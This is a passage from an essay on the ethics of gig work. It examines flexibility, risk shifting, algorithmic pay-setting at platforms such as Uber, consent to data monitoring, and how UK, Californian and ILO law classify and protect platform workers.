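If she can choose her evenings, she drives on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday and gains 30. If she has to work all five evenings or none, she gains 15. If the pay were 16, she would still gain 18 by choosing her evenings, but she would turn down the fixed schedule because it would leave her 5 worse off.

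Chen and colleagues found that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would have from a less flexible one. They also found that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work a fixed schedule at the same pay. Uber supplied the data and could review the paper, but only to check that Chen and colleagues did not misrepresent confidential information.

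This is good evidence that flexibility matters a great deal to Uber drivers, but it may matter less to other workers. Only a minority of the call-centre applicants in Mas and Pallais's experiment placed a high value on choosing their hours, and people like that minority are probably more likely to become drivers.

The estimate compares two ways of arranging hours at the same rate of pay, so it does not show whether that rate is fair. As with the courier, a large gain may only mean that a driver's alternatives are bad.

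### Small choices during a shift

Drivers also make many choices at work. Cameron says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* that a driver might complete a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the company's algorithm more than a hundred times. Some drivers follow its suggestions closely, hoping to benefit. Others try to manipulate it by switching the app off and on, moving to busier areas, or declining several rides in a row to push up the price.

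In *Remanufacturing Consent*, Cameron argues that these choices are narrow but real, and that they produce consent. By consent she means that drivers comply enthusiastically, not just that they agree to the terms. Whether drivers follow the suggestions or resist them, they stay online, which is what the company wants. Cameron calls this work a "good bad job", one that workers find attractive and meaningful in ways that hide its problems. But she thinks the consent is fragile, partly because drivers are independent contractors.

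Cameron's argument builds on the sociologist Michael Burawoy's study of how American factory workers in the 1970s came to cooperate with management. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) disputes the comparison, arguing that algorithmic management relies more on surveillance and opaque decisions than on consent. One Uber driver told the TUC, the British trade union federation, that he had about six seconds to accept each job and that the algorithm might withhold work if he rejected too many.

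Both accounts could be right about different drivers, or about the same driver on different days. Either way, a driver chooses between rides on terms the company has set. She may enjoy working out which ride pays best even if all of them pay badly.

### What the work pays

Newer research is less positive about earnings. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) reviews evidence that nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage, and that three in five had lost earnings because of technical problems with an app. About 30% relied on food assistance, twice the rate among comparable service employees. These figures come mainly from research published in 2022, so they are a better guide to the early 2020s than to current pay.

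Gig workers who need food assistance may have been poor before they joined a platform, so the figures do not prove that gig work made them poor. But Cameron and colleagues also cite evidence that people who turn to platforms after losing income do worse in the long run. A job that is easy to start could harm them in this way if it leaves them less time to look for a better one.

### Who pays for a quiet night

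In ordinary employment, a waiter earns his wage even if the restaurant is empty, and the owner bears the loss. A platform that pays by the task leaves much of that loss with the worker. The philosophers Friedemann Bieber and Jakob Moggia call this a risk shift, and they describe five ways in which firms bring it about. Boily (2020), in *Research Summary*, lists them, and a delivery firm could use them all:

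- **Short-term contracts** let the firm stop using a courier when orders fall, without having to dismiss her.
- **Flexible hours** let it buy thirty hours of her time one week and ten the next.
- **Flexible pay** makes her earnings fall with demand, for example when it pays her for each delivery.
- **Short-notice scheduling** lets it see how busy the evening is before it calls her in.
- **Reduced insurance** leaves her with less protection when she is ill or has no work.

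Suppose two couriers each work twenty nights a month. One is an employee who earns 60 a night, or 1,200 a month. The other is a gig worker who earns 4 per delivery and makes twenty deliveries on a busy night and ten on a quiet one. If half her nights are busy, she also earns 1,200. If only five are busy, she earns 1,000, and if fifteen are, she earns 1,400. Her average pay can be the same as the employee's, but if her rent and food cost 1,100 a month, a month with only five busy nights leaves her 100 short. The firm still pays the employee 1,200 that month, but it saves 200 on the gig courier when orders are lowest.

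The OECD points out that gig workers can lose their work as soon as demand drops, and that they have less access than other workers to payments that would replace the lost income.

Bieber and Moggia are mainly concerned with how gig work affects what they call planning agency, a person's ability to form long-term goals and organise her life around them. On the Blog of the APA, Bieber gives the examples of taking out a mortgage, enrolling in an evening course and coaching a child's sports team at weekends. To do these things, a person needs to know roughly how much she will earn or when she will be free. A gig courier may therefore have a complaint even if her average pay is quite good.

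Plumbers and shopkeepers also live with uncertain incomes, and few people think they are wronged when business is slow. Bieber and Moggia do not object to all gig work, and accept that higher pay or more freedom could compensate a worker for the risk. In the example, the gig courier's average pay includes nothing extra for her bad months. If she can choose her nights and values that choice enough, the arrangement may still suit her better than employment. If she has to work every night to pay the rent, she gets little in return for bearing the risk.

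They propose a levy on firms that shift risk in this way, which would fund insurance to steady gig workers' incomes. This would keep much of the flexibility and make the firms pay for some of the insecurity.

### The student and the parent

Bieber's student, who drives for holiday money, can choose her hours more freely than the single parent who drives to pay the rent. This can matter a lot. Suppose an app pays all drivers 24 an hour during the ten peak hours each week and 8 an hour at other times. The student drives only at peak times. The parent needs 600 a week.

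| | Peak hours | Other hours | Weekly pay | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10 | 0 | 240 | 24 |
| Parent | 10 | 45 | 600 | 10.9 |

The app offers both of them the same rates, but the parent earns less than half as much per hour. She also has less freedom to take time off, because she has to work three more hours at the lower rate to make up for each peak hour she misses. Thomas, an Uber driver whom Schor and colleagues interviewed, said that anyone who wanted to make a living wage had to drive every rush hour.

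Schor and colleagues divided the people they interviewed by how much they relied on the platforms. A quarter lived wholly or mainly on platform income, a third treated it as extra, and the rest fell in between. Those who treated it as extra were more satisfied and generally earned more per hour. They could turn down bad jobs and even break the rules. For example, Tamara, who delivered food, stayed in her car after dark and made customers come down to collect their orders, against company policy.

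Workers who needed the money felt they had to accept nearly everything. Charles, a courier whose criminal record made steady work hard to find, got whiplash when another driver hit him from behind during a delivery. He still delivered the order on time and won $100 for excellent customer service. In *Dependence and Heterogeneity in the Platform Labour Force*, Schor (2021) argues that fear of losing the work strengthens a platform's control over workers like him. The same software gives the platform less control over people who have another job or a pension.

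The sample was young and well educated, and it left out people who had already quit. Twelve of the 17 ride-hailing drivers lived mainly on the income, but none of the Airbnb hosts did, so some of the difference in satisfaction may come from the work itself. The couriers make a better comparison, because ten of them treated the income as extra and seven lived on it. Among the couriers, too, those who lived on the income had a worse experience.

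Even a worker's own opinion of a platform can be a poor guide to whether its terms are fair. Julian, a TaskRabbit worker, had lost his job and his home and was hiding his homelessness. He called TaskRabbit "a race to the bottom", but enjoyed much of the work and rated the platform a 10.

### Platform companies and broker platforms

Bieber, in *Labour Justice in the Platform Economy*, calls Uber and the delivery firm DoorDash platform companies because they sell a service to customers and buy the labour needed to provide it. TaskRabbit, by contrast, is a broker platform. It connects customers with workers, handles the payment and takes a cut, while workers set their own prices and choose their clients.

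The philosopher Daniel Halliday argues that employees give up freedom in return for security, and self-employed people do the reverse. He thinks Uber gives its drivers a fair share of neither an employee's security nor a freelancer's freedom. Bieber finds this persuasive for platform companies, though he wonders whether very high pay could make up for the lack of both. But the criticism does not fit TaskRabbit, whose workers have most of the freedoms of self-employment.

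Workers on a broker platform can still get a bad deal in two ways. If the platform has no serious rivals, it can charge a very high commission. And if many cleaners are competing for a few customers, the customers can offer very low pay. One TaskRabbit customer told Julian that the things she could get people to do for $10 were "almost exploitative". The platform makes such a bargain easier, but it is the customer who takes advantage of the worker.

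Bieber concludes that the underlying problem on every kind of platform is workers' weak bargaining power. He cites Schor and colleagues' finding that workers' satisfaction depends heavily on how much they rely on the income, and says the type of platform hardly matters. This slightly overstates their findings, since they also report large differences in pay and conditions between platforms. But he is probably right that letting a desperate cleaner set her own price will not help her much, because if she asks for 25 an hour, customers can hire someone who asks for 15.

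### Can the same terms be fair to one worker and not another?

Philosophers' accounts of exploitation give different answers. Wertheimer judges fairness by the competitive price, which should be the same for the student and the parent because they provide the same ride. On Valdman's account, the same rate could exploit the parent but not the student, because only the student can reasonably refuse it.

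It would be strange to conclude that the platform must pay the parent more for each ride. It may know nothing about either driver's rent. If it knew enough about her needs to pay her more, it could also use that information to pay her less, since she cannot refuse.

It would be better to set terms that are fair to people who depend on the work, and offer them to everyone. Some rules burden only these workers. For example, a penalty for declining rides hardly affects a student who can log off for a week, but it can force a parent to accept a ride that barely covers the petrol. Removing the penalty would help the parent without harming the student, unless customers had to wait so long that they stopped using the app.

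Other changes involve a trade-off. Favor, one of the delivery platforms in Schor and colleagues' study, guaranteed couriers minimum hourly pay, but it limited the number of shifts and penalised couriers who turned down deliveries. Couriers who lived on their earnings preferred it to Postmates, where they could wait for hours and earn nothing. A student might well prefer Postmates. Requiring every platform to work like Favor would take that option away, and defenders of gig work are right to count this as a disadvantage.

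The student's satisfaction may not show that the terms are fair even to her. Schor and Vallas's *Labor and the Platform Economy* cites a study of Boston Uber drivers in which occasional drivers knew less about their real costs than drivers who worked long hours. A student who counts the fares but forgets the wear on her car may think she earns 24 an hour when she earns 17, and she may never find out because she doesn't need the money.

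Her willingness to work can also affect the parent. Schor and Vallas report the researcher Alex Rosenblat's argument that a ready supply of occasional drivers reduces the pressure on platforms to offer work that people can live on. This resembles Basu's argument about the combined effect of many waivers. Bieber, by contrast, expects that platform workers would hold out for good terms if they all had other income. That seems plausible for someone who wants decent pay for her time, but less so for someone who drives because she is bored and would take almost any fare.

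### Is the platform to blame for the lack of better jobs?

Bieber thinks a platform can be to blame for how it treats its workers, but generally not for their lack of better options. Uber did not set the parent's rent or decide how much support the state gives single parents. If Uber disappeared, she would probably be worse off.

This is a fair reply to anyone who blames platforms for poverty in general, but it does not excuse unfair terms. In Zimmerman's island example, the factory owner who had nothing to do with the kidnapping did not coerce the stranded man but could still exploit him. Likewise, a platform that did not make the parent poor can still treat her unfairly by using her poverty to pay her less.

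Platforms may also have made some workers' alternatives worse. Suppose a taxi firm pays a driver 15 an hour until a ride-hailing platform takes its customers and the firm closes. Her best alternative is now worth 10 an hour, and the platform pays her 12. Accepting is sensible because she gains 2 an hour, but she still earns 3 less than before the platform arrived. Bieber accepts that ride-hailing probably harmed taxi companies, but thinks its effect on the wider job market has been rather limited. If so, the complaint that platforms worsened workers' alternatives is strongest for former taxi drivers and much weaker for students or laid-off shop assistants.

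Schor and Vallas add that online platforms can harm people who never join them. The platforms may help well-educated people take on work, such as cleaning, that poorer people used to get.

Taking customers from a rival is not usually wrong, even when the rival's workers lose their jobs, but much depends on how the platform won them. Schor and colleagues argue that platforms free-ride on conventional employers, because many satisfied gig workers get security and benefits from another job. In the United States, platforms have also avoided paying into unemployment insurance for their workers, and when the pandemic left many of those workers without income, the federal government had to support them. Bieber thinks people can exaggerate the free-riding problem, since workers with other income can insist on better terms.

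If the platform beat the taxi firm because its app found passengers faster, the driver lost her old job to ordinary competition. But if the platform won mainly because it didn't pay for drivers' insurance and the taxi firm did, it helped to put her in a position where 12 an hour was the best she could get, even though she chose the job.

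## What does a worker agree to when an algorithm sets the terms?

A ride-hailing driver agrees to the platform's terms when she signs up, and again each time she accepts a ride. Uber relied on drivers' agreement to individual rides in September 2026, after the campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought a collective action in Amsterdam over how Uber's software sets pay. According to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026), a spokesperson said that drivers are completely free to accept or refuse rides, and that the app shows them the destination and the pay first.

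The driver's acceptance of a ride is a better defence of its terms than a contract she once clicked through. She knows what the ride pays, it will be over in twenty minutes, and she can refuse it with one tap. But to choose well she also needs to know what she would lose by refusing, and to be able to leave if the terms get worse.

### Pay rules she cannot see

Suppose the app offers a driver 9 for a half-hour ride. If a similar ride at 12 is likely to come up within five minutes, she should wait. If the next offer will probably be 7, she should take the 9. She therefore needs to know more than the pay for one ride to decide whether to accept it.

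Uber's British drivers could once work out their pay from the time and distance of a trip, and the company took a fixed share of the fare. In 2023, it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some undisclosed factors. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the app stopped showing drivers what the passenger paid, and that Uber forbids drivers to ask. Uber now shows them its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

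A driver's consent can be valid even if she doesn't know the fare. A shop assistant rarely knows the profit on a coat she sells, and nobody thinks this cancels her employment contract. But not knowing the fare makes it hard for the driver to tell whether she is getting a fair share. The undisclosed pay formula is more of a problem for consent, because she has to decide which evenings to work and whether to lease a car without knowing how either decision will affect her income.

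### Terms that change after she has joined

The formula can also change after she has made those decisions. *FairFare* (2025), a study of American ride-hailing data, notes that Uber does not publish when or where it changes its pricing models, and that Uber says on its website it may test prices in ways it has not described.

Suppose a driver leases a car for three years because the current rates will cover the payments, and the platform cuts those rates after six months. If she keeps driving, that shows only that she prefers the new rates to paying for a car that earns nothing. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Another, who had complained to Uber about its share of a fare, described the reply as "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it".

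That reply assumes that agreeing to one ride means agreeing to the whole pay system. A driver can sensibly take the best ride on offer tonight and still object to the formula that set its pay.

### Fewer offers and the fear of refusing

A platform decides both who gets each offer and how much the offer pays. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports Worker Info Exchange's claim that Uber used to match passengers with drivers mostly by location and arrival time, but now uses increasingly complex software.

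Suppose ten couriers are waiting near a restaurant, and an app offers each order to them one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. If a courier drops from second place to eighth, she sees only the orders that seven others have turned down. On her phone, this looks the same as a quiet night. She cannot object to the lower ranking, or count it as a reason to leave, if she doesn't know about it.

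Penalties for refusing are a more direct threat to consent. If turning down a ride leads to worse offers for the rest of the evening, the driver has to weigh those later offers when deciding whether to accept it. Even suspecting a penalty can have this effect. A driver in Binns and colleagues' study described getting no offers for a while and wondering, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" He felt he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. He may have been wrong about the cause, but as long as he can't check, he has reason to act as if he were right.

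### Ratings that stay behind

A worker who dislikes a platform's terms can join another, but she usually cannot take her ratings with her. Suppose a courier earns 14 an hour because her excellent record brings her better orders. A rival pays established couriers 15 but pays newcomers only 11 for their first 400 hours. If she moves, she earns 1,200 less over those hours, then needs another 1,200 hours at the higher rate to make up the loss. At 40 hours a week, she breaks even after 40 weeks. Losing her ratings works like a fee for quitting, though her contract lists no such fee.

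A worker can lose her job because of bad ratings. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts with no human involvement, in some cases because of low customer ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

### How software can find the lowest acceptable pay

Individualised pay is pay that an algorithm sets separately for each worker or task, using data about the worker. Suppose Rosa and Eva deliver meals for the same firm, and the work of each is worth 20 an hour to it. Rosa supports two children and has few other options, so her reservation wage is 8. Eva could go back to a café job, and hers is 14. The firm knows none of this, but its software could estimate what each of them will take:

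1. It offers both of them deliveries that pay about 15 an hour, and both accept.
2. It lowers the offers to 13. Rosa still accepts, but Eva starts to decline.
3. It raises Eva's offers to 14.50, and she accepts again.
4. It keeps lowering Rosa's offers. She accepts 11 and then 9, but declines 7.50.
5. It settles on 8.50 for Rosa and 14.50 for Eva.

| | Reservation wage | Pay | Her gain | The firm's gain |
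|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 8 | 8.50 | 0.50 | 11.50 |
| Eva | 14 | 14.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 |

Both women consent to every delivery, both gain, and nobody lies to them about the pay. Rosa still earns 6 an hour less than Eva for identical work, because she needs the money more. The software doesn't need data about her children to produce this result, because each time she accepts a low offer, the firm learns that it can probably offer her less.

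A defender of individualised pay could say that it creates work. If the firm had to offer both women the same rate, it could pay 14.50 and gain 11 in total, or pay 8.50, lose Eva and gain 11.50. It would choose 8.50, so Eva would have no job and Rosa would earn no more than before.

That is correct for these numbers, but a small change reverses the result. If Eva's reservation wage were 13, a single rate of 13.50 would bring the firm 13 in total, more than the 11.50 from Rosa alone. Rosa would then earn 13.50 too, because with a single rate the firm could not attract Eva without also paying Rosa more. With individualised pay, workers who can refuse bad offers no longer raise the pay of those who cannot.

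The same technique often has a better effect on customers than on workers. A cinema that charges each person the most she would pay will tend to give poor people a discount, whereas an employer that pays each person the least she would accept will tend to pay poor people less.

Locke would probably have objected to Rosa's pay, as he did to the overpriced ship's anchor. Wertheimer's fair price would be the same for both women. Ferguson could reply that the firm does Rosa no wrong if her consent is valid, however unfair her pay is. Her consent to each delivery looks valid, unless the firm had a duty to tell her how it uses her past choices.

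In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser distinguishes an unfair process from an unfair result. He thinks opaque, constantly changing pay makes the process unfair, even if a worker ends up with a decent sum. The result is also unfair if the platform keeps too much of the surplus. He adds that platforms can expose weaknesses that powerful companies could not previously use. Rosa's case is an example, because a firm that posts one rate for everyone cannot profit from her particular need. Susser accepts that people who drive only for a little extra cash may not be exploited.

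Making Rosa an employee would not solve the problem by itself, because an employer could still personalise pay above the minimum wage, as Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions* points out. A minimum wage of 12 would raise Rosa's pay by 3.50, but she would still earn less than Eva.

### Dubal's account of ride-hailing

The law professor Veena Dubal spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, based on changing formulas and detailed data such as location, demand and individual behaviour. The term also covers software that assigns jobs, because an hour with three rides pays more than an hour with one.

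Drivers told Dubal that the extra pay for busy areas differed from one driver to another in the same place, and that they did not know why. They also relied on bonuses for completing a target number of rides. Those who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling. One part-time driver said, "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes."

Dubal argues that companies use data to reward the behaviour they want and punish other behaviour by withholding work, and that they may pay some workers as little as those workers would accept. She proposes banning the practice and not allowing workers to waive the ban.

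Her fieldwork is good evidence of what this kind of pay is like for workers. But drivers who join protest groups are probably unhappier than most, and they cannot see the software any better than other drivers. Her definition is also broader than the practice in Rosa's case. It includes a driver who earns more because she is nearer the airport, even if the software has no information about how badly she needs the money.

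### Uber drivers' pay before and after 2023

Binns and colleagues had better data on pay. British drivers have a legal right to a copy of the data that Uber holds on them, and Worker Info Exchange used this right on behalf of 258 drivers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Binns and colleagues compared the years before and after the start of dynamic pricing, adjusting for inflation but not deducting costs such as fuel:

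| Average hourly pay | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a ride | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time on the way to a passenger or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it does not. Most of the fall seems to have come from longer waits, which drivers in the study blamed on the number of new drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

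Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, but its mean share stayed at 25%. The mean share across trips can stay the same while the total amount the company takes changes. Suppose one passenger pays 10 and another pays 40. If Uber keeps a quarter of each fare, it gets 12.50. If it keeps 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its mean share is still 25%, but it gets 17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of higher fares. The amount it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, was 38% higher than in the period from 2020 to early 2022, though that period included the pandemic.

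In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the study's figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It also said that its average share over a week had been stable for several years, and that thousands of drivers "continue to make the positive choice" to work with it.

The drivers in the study volunteered through a campaign group, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Their study is good evidence that these drivers' pay fell and that Uber's share now varies a great deal, but much weaker evidence that the new pricing caused the fall.

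The economists Worker Info Exchange hired for the Amsterdam case estimate larger losses, averaging £5,337 a year for two-thirds of British drivers and €7,508 a year for 48% of Dutch drivers. These averages cover only the drivers who lost money, so the average effect across all drivers is smaller.

### Does Uber personalise pay?

Uber sets pay trip by trip, using factors it does not fully disclose. Dubal cites videos in which drivers sitting next to each other receive different offers for the same ride. In early 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on matching trips to drivers' preferences and behaviour, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

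This evidence does not prove that Uber estimates the lowest pay each driver would accept and offers her slightly more. Two drivers might get different offers because the company is testing prices at random, or because its software expects one of them to cancel. In a 2021 letter, Uber called the suggestion that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal says there is no way to judge whether this is true. The chief executive's later remark does not flatly contradict the letter, since sending a driver the long trips she likes is different from paying her less for them. But "the right price to the right driver" sounds like more than matching drivers with trips they like.

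Binns and colleagues did not test for personalised offers. That test would require data on what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, including offers they turned down. If drivers with a history of accepting low pay regularly got lower offers for the same trip, that would be strong evidence of personalised pay. Uber could run this comparison with its own records.

### Power and foresight

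Some objections to algorithmic management apply whether or not pay is personalised. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022), the political theorists James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that platforms' algorithms can help their owners and managers dominate workers by holding unchecked power over them. This power belongs to the owners and managers rather than the software, which lets a few managers change the pay, offers and discipline of thousands of people who can't see or contest the rules.

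Consent does not remove this kind of domination. A courier may be happy with this month's pay and still depend on a company that could cut it tomorrow without explanation. Robert Taylor would answer that she is safe if she can easily switch to a rival. That is a good answer for someone who already uses three apps, but it doesn't help the courier who needs forty weeks to recover from losing her ratings when she switches.

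In *Freedom under algorithms* (2025), Donoghue argues that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the results of their choices. He imagines a woman who orders the healthiest dish on the menu but always gets something else, apparently at random. She can order whatever she likes, but her orders do nothing for her health. Similarly, a driver who works Friday nights to earn more does not really control her income if the link between Fridays and pay keeps changing.

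Donoghue thinks algorithms weaken workers' foresight, partly because algorithms are complex and partly because workers cannot read them as they read people. An employee may learn, for example, that her manager is generous after lunch and strict before a deadline. The comparison is slightly too favorable to human managers, who can be moody, secretive and unfair. But a worker can at least ask a manager what went wrong, and colleagues with the same manager can warn her.

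Binns and colleagues found some evidence that pay became harder for drivers to predict. They trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from more than sixty features, such as distance and time of day. Models trained on one year's trips usually predicted the next year's pay well, but one trained on 2022 was useless for 2023, when the pricing changed. A model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well, so the new system was not random. Drivers may be able to learn it in time, but no driver has the researchers' pooled data, and what drivers learn will stop being useful if the company changes the formula again.

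### How workers push back

Drivers have found ways to recover some of this information and power. Before Uber banned the practice, some asked passengers what they had paid. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together just before flights landed, so that the software would detect a shortage and raise the price. American DoorDash couriers ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging one another to turn down any order that paid less than $7.

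These tactics show that workers have some power, and that many who keep working do not accept the terms as fair. The tactics usually work only if many couriers take part, because a courier who takes the $5 order weakens everyone else's refusal. Individualised pay could make this harder, because the platform could raise its offers only to the couriers who refuse and keep sending low ones to those who always accept.

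Rosa could try refusing low offers on her own so that the software classifies her as someone like Eva. At first she would lose little, because at 8.50 she gains only 0.50 an hour from working. But as the rent comes due, she will need money more urgently and her reservation wage will fall, so she will lose more with each refusal, while Eva can keep refusing for much longer.

### Consent to monitoring

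Software can learn from a worker's choices only if the company records them. Employers sometimes say workers have agreed to this recording, but European regulators generally do not accept that agreement as valid consent.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people must give consent freely, know what they are consenting to, and be able to withdraw it at any time. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, says that employees can seldom consent freely. An employee asked to agree to cameras at work will probably worry about what happens if she says no. The same regulators took a similar view in an earlier opinion and extended it to freelancers in comparable relationships.

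The Board makes an exception when refusing has no bad consequences. If a film crew wants to record part of an office, employees can validly consent to appear as long as those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. A courier has no such alternative, because the app can't send her orders if she turns off location tracking.

This standard is stricter than the one most philosophers apply to accepting a job, since it can invalidate a worker's consent even if nobody has threatened her. But the stricter standard does her little harm, because she keeps the job and the company has to justify the monitoring in some other way.

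A company can often process workers' data without their consent. It may process data that it needs to carry out a contract, or for a legitimate interest that the worker's own interests do not outweigh. In 2019, Greece's data-protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly because it had told employees that it relied on their consent when other grounds were appropriate, which gave them the false impression that they had a choice.

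A delivery platform needs a courier's location to send her to a nearby restaurant, but it is much harder to argue that it needs a record of every offer she has turned down to work out the lowest pay she would accept.

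## Which protections apply whatever the platform contract says?

A delivery platform in the European Union must justify its use of a courier's data whether or not she is an employee. Most other protections at work depend on her employment status. Employees usually have a right to a minimum wage and paid holidays, while self-employed people get only what they can negotiate.

Suppose a courier earns 11 an hour and works 30 hours a week for 46 weeks of the year. If she is self-employed, she makes 15,180. If she is an employee with a minimum wage of 12 and six weeks of paid holiday, she makes 18,720. The firm saves 3,540 a year by calling her self-employed, and it can choose that label because it writes the contract. If a court accepted the label, she would in effect waive the minimum wage by signing the contract, even though the law does not let her waive it directly.

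### Car valeters and Uber drivers

British courts moved away from relying on the label in written contracts in *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011). Twenty men cleaned cars for Autoclenz. Their contracts described them as self-employed, said they could send someone else to do the work, and said that neither side had to offer or accept any. In practice, the company set the pay for each car and expected the men to turn up every day and do the cleaning themselves.

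In an ordinary commercial dispute, a person who signs a contract is usually bound by its terms. But the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider bargaining power when deciding whether the written terms of a work contract reflect the real agreement, because the employer often dictates the terms and the worker has to take them or go without the job. The written terms in that case did not reflect the real agreement, so the workers who brought the case could claim the minimum wage and holiday pay.

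*Uber v Aslam* (2021) went further. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed to be "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed. Workers get the minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal. Uber's contract described the company as a booking agent for drivers who ran their own businesses and made a separate contract with each passenger.

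The Supreme Court unanimously decided for the drivers. It relied on five facts:

- Uber set the fares.
- Uber wrote the contract, and drivers could not change it.
- Uber monitored how many rides a driver refused, and logged her off for a while if she refused too many.
- Uber used passengers' ratings to manage drivers, and could end the relationship with those who scored badly.
- Uber kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other beyond a single ride.

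The Court accepted that drivers chose when and where to work. But while they were working, they could earn more only by driving for longer.

In *Autoclenz*, the judges still looked for what the two sides had really agreed. In *Uber v Aslam*, the court held that judges should not start with the contract, because Parliament created these rights to protect people in a weak position from the companies that write such contracts. A driver who had read every clause and sincerely wanted to be self-employed would still be a worker if the facts of the working relationship made them one. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the religious foundation whose staff insisted they were volunteers.

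The Court also upheld a finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged on in their area and willing to take rides. A month later, Uber promised its British drivers the minimum wage, but only from when they accepted a ride until they dropped off the passenger.

A test based on facts can also favour the platform. In 2023, the same Court held that Deliveroo riders were not in an employment relationship for the purpose of collective bargaining rights, mainly because they really could send a substitute, with almost no restrictions. This gives platforms a reason to change their working arrangements as well as their contracts. A rider who needs the minimum wage gains little from a right to send a substitute, though it is valuable to one who wants to rent out her account.

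### Proposition 22

California took almost the opposite route. In 2018 its Supreme Court adopted a test that treated workers as employees unless the company could show, among other things, that their work was outside its usual business, which was hard for a ride-hailing company to show about driving. The legislature wrote the test into law in 2019. Uber, Lyft and other platforms then spent about $200 million promoting Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made their drivers independent contractors. Almost 59% of voters approved it in November 2020.

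The measure applies only if the company leaves drivers free to choose their hours, refuse any particular ride, work for rival apps and take other jobs. It also guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it. If the minimum wage is 12 an hour, the guarantee is 14.40. A driver who spends a third of each hour waiting is guaranteed 9.60 an hour, before subtracting most of her costs.

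The driver Hector Castellanos and a trade union argued that Proposition 22 was invalid because California's constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation. In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, reasoning that voters may also legislate on the subject. The court did not decide whether drivers are independent in practice, and did not need to, because the measure had settled their status.

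Proposition 22 binds even a driver who voted against it and would rather be an employee, so her consent cannot justify it. Its defenders can say that it respects many drivers' wish to stay independent, but they have to argue, as supporters of a minimum wage do, that it is good for drivers or for the public.

### Halliday's test

Courts look for whether a company controls a worker, but they say less about why that control should give her a right to holiday pay. Daniel Halliday's view that employees trade freedom for security offers a reason and suggests a test for hard cases. Under this test, the company that directs a worker's work owes her an employee's security if she has given up much of the freedom of running her own business.

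An Uber driver can take any day off, but unlike a self-employed plumber, she cannot set her prices or build up a list of regular customers. Proposition 22 protects the freedom to take days off but does not cover prices or customers, so by Halliday's standard it probably requires too little of the companies.

The test sets no threshold for how much freedom is enough. A parent who cares far more about choosing her hours than setting her prices might think Uber gives her the freedom that matters. Someone who favors state provision could also ask why companies should provide sick pay at all. If everyone had good public insurance, classification would matter much less.

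### Convention 193

The ILO's Convention 193 on platform work avoids part of this dispute by covering platform workers whatever their status. The International Labour Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). A government that ratifies it may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers, but only where they raise special problems, and it must explain why.

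Employment status still matters for some rights, such as the minimum wage, so Article 9 requires governments to ensure workers are classified correctly, "guided mainly by the facts". De Stefano says this is the first ILO convention to include the principle, though a non-binding recommendation did so in 2006. Article 9 does not specify which facts make someone an employee, so a British court and a Californian one could classify the same driver differently.

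Article 5 gives workers a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts them in imminent and serious danger, without "undue consequences". A worker in the position of Lamson, the hatchet painter, could refuse the task and keep the job. The right matters on platforms because workers can lose out by refusing work even when nobody threatens them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. The right covers a threatening passenger or an icy road much better than slow harm, such as years of breathing exhaust fumes.

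Several articles cover platforms' use of automated systems. Platforms must tell workers before they start that these systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and how far this affects their conditions and access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them, and for a review if a decision withholds their pay, suspends their account or ends their work. Platforms must provide both with "appropriate human involvement". Article 17 requires governments to prohibit deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

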